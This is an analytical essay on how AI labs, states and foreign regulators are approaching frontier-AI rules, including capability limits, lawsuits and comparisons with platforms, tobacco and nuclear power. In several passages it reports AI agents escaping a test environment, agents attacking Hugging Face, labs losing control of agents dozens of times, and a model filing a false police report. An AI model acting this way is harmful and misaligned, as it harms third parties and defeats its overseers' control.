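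But voluntary commitments can also lead to law. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, about two years before California made large developers do so. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Once six large companies have hired outside auditors, they will find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is unworkable.

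### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's own proposal is more ambitious than the accord but less definite. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

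They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The loss, *L*, is the negative average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that labs agreed not to go below until they could meet the safety condition.

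*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it argued that the rules must be shared so that careful labs are not left behind. After an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily halted both training and tests of its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

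OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's perplexity scores a week earlier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that they reveal a problem with the measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training after the initial stage, which perplexity doesn't capture. If labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.2 without reaching it.

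Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because models divide text into pieces differently. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so a model that uses them can score worse without being a worse model.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies could game it, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would also push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, so their models could keep getting more capable while their loss stayed the same.

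These objections are reasonable, and OpenAI's own figures support the first. Still, each lab has an incentive to prefer the measure that restricts it least. Publishing the figures does not commit Anthropic to stopping at any point on the curve.

Kaplan describes labs adopting the limits individually. That wording may reflect antitrust law, which could make it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products. If so, a statute would be useful even to labs that all wanted the same limit.

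The table compares these proposals with California's law, SB 53.

| Proposal | What a company does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Sets up a safety team, controls and internal standards | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board |
| OpenAI's limits | Stays within an agreed capability level until it can show safeguards | Not specified |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Publishes measurements and admits outside evaluators | Evaluators it invites |
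| SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents | The state, with fines of up to $1 million |

The evaluators in the third row come from a plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company says it will let people from several outside organisations work inside it to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have.

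Outside access to an AI lab can be useful, but it has limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

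That is a sensible reason, since publishing such details could speed up the race. METR also had the right to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. But readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust, and Anthropic decided what they could see. A public inspector could keep the same secrets without needing the company's permission to act on them.

### Do large labs want rules that keep small rivals out?

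Marc Andreessen made this charge in a June 2023 essay, using the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. In his version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and AI executives who would profit from less competition are the bootleggers. Andreessen has his own stake in the argument, because his firm invests in start-ups that such rules could burden.

Some compliance costs are the same for companies of every size. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion and 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large lab might be willing to pay if the law kept several start-ups out of its market.

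But in California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in this example would avoid those duties, and a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to drive a company of that size out of business. SB 53 would therefore be a poor way to keep start-ups out, if that was why Anthropic supported it.

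The charge is stronger against a licensing system. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that developers of the most powerful models should need a government licence. A new company might have to pay to get one before it had earned anything. Legislators could exempt small firms to protect competition, but the exemption would then miss any small developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

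Rules can also affect competition in ways that have little to do with a company's size. A requirement to be able to shut a model down is much harder to meet for a company that lets anyone download its models. A capability cap that applied to every lab would mostly hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Requiring proof of safety to exceed the cap might then favour whichever labs could afford the most research.

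Laws that target the largest developers can also fail to cover those developers' models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 operations in a training run, often far less, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, covers models trained with more than that amount, including later fine-tuning. The Claude models may exceed the threshold if McCandlish left fine-tuning out of his figures, but if they fall below it, the law leaves out much of what Anthropic sells.

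Open opposition to regulation seems to be more common than this kind of disguised self-interest. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted patterns of regulatory capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or is mere "red tape" were among the most common. The count covers only what journalists reported around these four events, and doesn't measure which arguments changed the law.

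### Why a lab might mean it

The best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that labs know things that governments need to know. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's figures included three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest well ahead of the company's best public one. If a company with that information believed its products could cause a catastrophe and said nothing, people would rightly condemn it later, as they condemned Exxon over climate change. A company's financial motive is a reason to check its warning, but doesn't make the warning false.

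A lab may also want rules because it would fall behind competitors if it were careful alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a version of this argument mathematically, with a regulator, a company that builds general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, then the companies choose how much to invest in safety and performance. Appropriate standards for both kinds of company can leave both better off than no regulation would, because each can count on the other to do its part, but weak standards that apply only to the specialists can backfire.

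So a company can sincerely want a strict rule that also helps it commercially. The model can't show that any real lab thinks this way, and it covers a developer and its customers, not two labs racing each other. But OpenAI made a similar argument when it said careful labs needed shared rules.

Companies' knowledge is less helpful to legislators if they share only the convenient parts. Tran and colleagues found that businesses have offered relatively little evidence in federal consultations on AI. Legislators may do better with a legal right to see internal test results than with more advice from the people who ran the tests.

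Speaking openly also has risks for the company. Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model helped prompt the first serious federal bill on frontier AI. Two months after the warning, the Commerce Department forced another Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market. The warning may not have caused that decision, but a lab that persuades officials its models are dangerous can't choose how those officials respond.

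### Can safety research become an argument against regulation?

Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technical work to change the law, by making voluntary standards look like an adequate substitute for binding rules. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued that programmers had designed file-sharing software partly to escape copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law in this way and getting it changed, which companies mainly do by lobbying.

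Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, the tests labs run to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Labs describe these tests as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, but when legislators propose binding rules, they say the science is "nascent" and needs more research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for that research through the AI Safety Fund. Yew and Judge compare this with credit-rating agencies, which had a reason to give generous ratings because the banks whose bonds they rated were paying them.

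In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act would not cover open-source software, and the final law included an exemption. A European Parliament document said that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using AI to check a model's answers against written principles, "ensures" that the model follows them, though no current training method can guarantee this.

Most of this evidence is companies' own statements, so it is better evidence that they made these arguments than that the arguments worked. Many others also wanted the EU's open-source exemption, which doesn't free the most powerful general-purpose models from the AI Act's safety duties. Yew and Judge say that the techniques may well protect people, but that officials should also ask how a technique affects the law.

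Amodei's argument about SB 1047 may also have been correct. If a legislature writes a poor test into a statute, companies may have to keep running it for years after researchers have found a better one. But a lab that says the science is too young should be able to say what would make it mature enough. Otherwise, it can make the same argument every year. Anthropic has at least moved on from its 2024 position. In 2026 it supported the Massachusetts bill requiring outside tests every four months.

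### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Google has used this kind of argument as well as OpenAI. In March 2025 it told the US government that in the "global AI competition", "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Abiri argues that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions:

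- A country that moves faster will keep its lead.
- Regulation slows companies down a lot.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

He counters the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals can catch up that fast, he says, a country gains very little by giving up safety rules. In the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title, each country deregulates because it fears the other, and both end up facing more cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and AI they can't control.

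The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which used a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people preferred. That is a poor measure of military or scientific strength. A shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because a short delay could erase a country's small lead. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, even a few months could matter a great deal.

Abiri bases the second assumption partly on environmental law. Reviews of research on environmental regulation have generally found only small effects on competitiveness. He goes too far in saying that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", since both companies also needed investors, better batteries and substantial government support. Pollution rules are also only a rough guide to AI, where development is much faster.

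But the laws that American labs have fought over are fairly light. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents would not plausibly delay a company with billions in revenue by months. The argument about China is more relevant to a power to block releases or a cap on capability, which could make American labs fall behind unless Chinese developers accepted similar limits. A lab that uses this argument against a disclosure law should have to say how long the law would delay it.

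### When is a request for regulation credible?

Saying "please regulate us" is weak evidence of a company's sincerity if an insincere company would find it just as useful to say. It is stronger evidence when the company names a particular bill, accepts a disadvantage to itself and says the same thing in private.

Naming a bill matters because a company can support regulation in general and still oppose every version that might pass. Facebook came close to this when it ran ads calling for new internet rules while resisting specific ones. OpenAI's 2023 statement named no bill and proposed little regulation of the products it was then selling. By September 2026 the company was backing four California bills, which was an improvement, although it had opposed the Massachusetts testing bill a few weeks earlier.

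Anthropic does well on this test because it endorsed SB 53 before the final vote and supported the Massachusetts bill. It is harder to judge how much of a burden Anthropic was accepting. Outside testing every four months would be demanding, but probably less so for Anthropic, which already invites evaluators in, than for some of its rivals. There is less evidence on Google and Meta. Both signed the White House Accord, but neither endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and Meta praised it too late to help it pass.

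A company can also show that it is serious by making a sacrifice before any law requires it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. The September pause was presumably a bigger sacrifice. Neither action commits OpenAI to doing the same next time, when the commercial pressure may be greater.

Companies' private statements are usually the hardest to check. Facebook's internal documents about weakening the EU's privacy law became public only after the law had passed. Lobbying records, executives' donations and letters to governors can give earlier clues. But an executive's donation may not reflect the company's view, as OpenAI said of the super PAC that Brockman funded.

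A lab's private and public positions can match and still reveal little about which rules it would accept. OpenAI's private lobbying over GPT-3 in Brussels in 2022 matched its public request a year later for lighter treatment of less powerful systems, but neither position would have burdened it much. Legislators could learn more by asking each lab, before a vote, to state in writing which clauses of a bill it accepts and which it is asking them to remove.

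## How far does the comparison between platforms and AI labs hold?

The comparison holds best for the laws that AI labs now face, because regulators and prosecutors are applying rules and legal arguments they first developed against social-media companies. It holds partly for public support. Banning chatbots would be very unpopular, but a government can hold back a new model without taking away anything people already use. The comparison is weakest for harms, because cities could correct their rules after seeing what Airbnb did to housing, whereas some AI disasters might leave no chance to do so.

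### States use the case against Meta as a model

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

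The eight states suing OpenAI are copying New Mexico's case against Meta, which cost Meta $942 million, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They rely mainly on consumer-protection law, so the outcome depends largely on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product's safety. Section 230 is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in the Meta case, because it covers material that someone else provided, and ChatGPT writes its own answers.

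Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that those answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' evidence may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

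Eight states is far fewer than the 42 whose attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so anger at AI companies extends beyond the president's opponents. More suits may follow, since 42 states led by New York are investigating OpenAI. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and the privacy group EPIC supported that case in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, arguing that "No law has an AI exemption".

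Some of the states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A consumer-protection case is a strange way to deal with that risk. Nobody knows how to prove that a model is aligned, so the order would in effect ban OpenAI from developing these models while its rivals continued.

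California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Its case is closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses unfair-competition and public-nuisance law to challenge how OpenAI tests its models. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet.

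Older laws like these may threaten the labs more than the new statutes they lobbied over. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. California's unfair-competition law caps them at $2,500, but a widely used product can produce many violations. If a court counted a million, the total could reach $2.5 billion.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in Europe

The EU wrote its Digital Services Act mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, but the act now also covers part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must meet the same duties on risk assessment, audits and data access as the largest social networks.

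As with Uber, officials had to fit a new service into an existing legal category. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT could do this once OpenAI connected it to the web. Stan points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that the platform label would have brought protection from liability.

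The designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's web search, but many conversations don't involve a search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Commission has not decided whether it does.

Even on that reading, the strictest duties apply only to services with many users, so they would not cover a dangerous model that has few users or is still in testing. The AI Act is better suited to those risks.

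### Australia applies its child-safety rules to chatbots

In Australia, the technology industry drafted codes on harmful material, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, made them binding. Six of the codes cover services including companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. Since March 2026, these chatbots have had to either stop generating sexually explicit and other unsuitable material for children or check users' ages. They must also offer crisis and mental-health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to an eSafety statement carried by Medianet (2026).

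The Digital Duty of Care Act, which parliament passed on 25 November, goes further. Online services must assess their risks in writing every year, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). The Act covers chatbot providers as well as social media and games. *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue and that people harmed by a breach can sue.

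The lower house also amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them. The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

These rules fit the harm they address reasonably well. But none of them addresses whether a model could break out of a test environment or help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators may gain experience with AI labs that helps them write rules for those risks later, or legislators may feel they have already dealt with AI.

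### Release before the rules exist

Like platform companies, AI labs released products to the public before governments had written rules for them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators then had to write those rules for products that millions of people were already using.

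An AI lab can cause harm before it launches anything, whereas Uber could not cause much congestion in a city until it launched there. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still training and testing them, so a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the attack.

### Are chatbots too popular to ban?

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than Uber had when New York dropped its first attempt at a cap. Companies build AI models into their own products, so removing the models would disrupt businesses as well as individual users. An outright ban on chatbots in a large democracy is therefore hard to imagine.

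At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. The regulator might not have got these changes by asking.

Popularity protects a product category better than it protects any one company. Someone who loses ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini in minutes, much as riders in Austin switched to smaller companies when Uber left. Popularity protects unreleased models least, because nobody depends on them yet. But the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 even though people were already using it.

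This matters for safety because the strictest proposals concern the next generation of models. Legislators could require tests before release, or limit training, without restricting existing chatbots. A company that responded to such a law by warning its users they were about to lose ChatGPT would be misleading them.

### No taxi industry to fight back

The taxi companies and hotels that fought the platforms had money, associations and an obvious grievance. In Germany, the taxi industry got UberPop banned within months. AI labs have no single opponent like that, although authors, publishers and actors have fought them over copyright and the use of people's voices.

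Licensed professions may come to play a similar role. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with support from the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers. The ban may protect patients, but it also limits cheap competition for therapists.

Frontier AI labs face no equivalent of the taxi industry, which makes an early, organised backlash less likely. It also reduces the risk of rules like the Dutch requirement for on-board computers in taxis, which drivers wanted to keep partly because it deterred amateurs. The disadvantage is that the people who might suffer in a future catastrophe don't know who they are, so they cannot form an association. Non-profits, worried researchers and state prosecutors have to act for them.

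### National security

The American government wants powerful AI for its own use and worries about rivals getting it first. This gives the labs allies that platform companies never had, since no government thought it needed Uber to stay ahead of China. A backlash in Washington is therefore less likely as long as officials see the labs mainly as an advantage.

Officials who come to see a model as a threat can act much faster than a city council, as they did with Fable 5. According to Hashim and Irwin, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report in October on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and former Uber executive, to set up a way to report incidents.

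This kind of backlash could improve safety because it targets dangerous abilities and because officials can use classified information that state legislators never see. Its main weakness is secrecy. If officials decide privately which models are too dangerous, outsiders can't easily tell whether the officials have missed a risk or are favouring a company they like.

### A few companies that disagree in public

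Uber and Lyft were bitter rivals, but they campaigned together in Austin and for Proposition 22. The leading AI labs often take opposite sides on a bill, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois and Massachusetts. When one lab tells a legislator that a rule is impossible to follow, the legislator can therefore ask a competitor that supports the rule whether that is true.

As a result, strict rules become more likely and probably better, because the companies have a reason to expose the flaws in each other's arguments. But a lab may also support a rule because the rule would hurt a rival more than the lab.

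Disagreeing with the rest of the industry does not protect a lab from the backlash, and voters and judges may not care which lab supported which bill. In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving more than one company's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that ABC News attributed to an Anthropic model.

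### Staff who can refuse or resign

The employees who got OpenAI's president to stop funding a super PAC had more influence than most of Uber's staff did. They also know things outsiders don't. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Mark MacGann, by comparison, leaked the Uber Files years after leaving Uber.

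Warnings like these make a backlash more likely and make it happen sooner. They are mostly useful for safety, because staff can tell legislators which tests a company skipped and which risks it downplayed.

Staff don't always push for caution, though. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Resignations can also leave a lab with fewer people willing to object. If models take over more of the research, as several labs intend, the remaining staff will have less bargaining power.

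### Harm that legislators can't undo

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a familiar cycle for technologies such as cars and television. Companies promote the benefits, problems build up, the public demands action and politicians respond. The cycle works fairly well if the problems build up slowly and the early ones are survivable.

A mistake in regulating short lets can be corrected later, and the losses in the meantime are limited. One analysis estimated that New York's Local Law 18 saved a typical renter $52 a year. If a mistake had made the law useless for two years, a typical renter would have lost about $104, or $350 at the top of the estimated range. The council could then have amended the law, and renters would have benefited from that point on. If the law had been too strict, the council could have loosened it and hosts could have started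 letting again.

For AI, suppose that without good rules there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that good rules would halve it. Both numbers are invented, because nobody can measure the real ones. Over two years:

- without the rules, the chance is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%
- with the rules, it is 1 − 0.995² ≈ 1%

A two-year delay therefore adds about one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay adds about 10,000 expected deaths. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, it would add about 100.

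In roughly 99 cases out of 100 the delay would make no difference, so legislators would probably conclude that waiting had been sensible. In the remaining case they could change the law afterwards, but people would already have died. If people had permanently lost control of an AI system, they might not be able to enforce a new law.

Hashim and Irwin quote Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that AI systems may become fully capable of improving themselves in 2027. If he is right, a two-year delay starting now would cover the period when the rules are needed most, though Anthropic benefits from people believing that AI is advancing quickly.

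However, this doesn't justify passing any strict law quickly, because a bad rule can also cause lasting harm if it gives people false confidence or blocks better rules, as a three-year ban on new state laws might. Many disasters that current bills count as catastrophic, such as an attack that killed 50 people, would also be terrible but still leave a government able to learn from them.

Smaller incidents may provide some warning. According to the Iowa Attorney General, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. A backlash to that kind of accident is useful if it leads to better testing and containment, since a backlash after an irreversible disaster would come too late.

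### Would tobacco, oil or nuclear power be a better comparison?

Tobacco is a better guide to the lawsuits. American states began suing cigarette companies in 1994, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The cases also forced the companies to release internal documents showing how much they had known about the dangers of smoking. If AI lawsuits follow the same path, states' demands for test results and staff messages may matter more than their claims for money.

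Tobacco also shows that one company may want rules its rivals oppose. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would help Philip Morris, the market leader. The comparison with AI is weaker on evidence of harm. Smoking kills gradually and predictably, and doctors had established the danger decades before the states sued. For the worst AI risks, there may never be comparable evidence from past victims.

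The oil industry offers two comparisons with AI. On climate change, oil companies helped delay action while the damage accumulated, which resembles the problem of waiting two years for AI rules. The history of oil spills shows how a sudden accident can affect a stalled bill. Congress had argued over liability for spills for about 15 years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. By August 1990, Congress had passed a law that raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. Double hulls addressed the cause of that kind of spill, so a hurried response to an accident can still address the right problem.

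Nuclear power is the closest comparison for the worst AI risks, because a rare accident can do enormous damage and the technology has military uses. In 2023, OpenAI itself suggested an international body for superintelligence, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. A nuclear company needs a licence before it builds a reactor, which is the opposite of Uber's approach. A similar rule for AI would require labs to get approval before they trained or released their most powerful models, instead of reporting problems afterwards.

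The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the backlash that an accident can provoke. It caused no detectable injuries, but the regulator imposed new requirements across the industry and approved no new reactors for construction until 2012. High costs had already led utilities to cancel many orders, so the accident only partly explains the gap in approvals. To the extent that the backlash kept coal plants running longer, it probably caused deaths from air pollution.

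The platform cases suggest that a company suffers mainly for its own conduct, but the history of nuclear power suggests that one operator's accident can change the rules for every operator. Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because each had a direct interest in how safely the others ran theirs.
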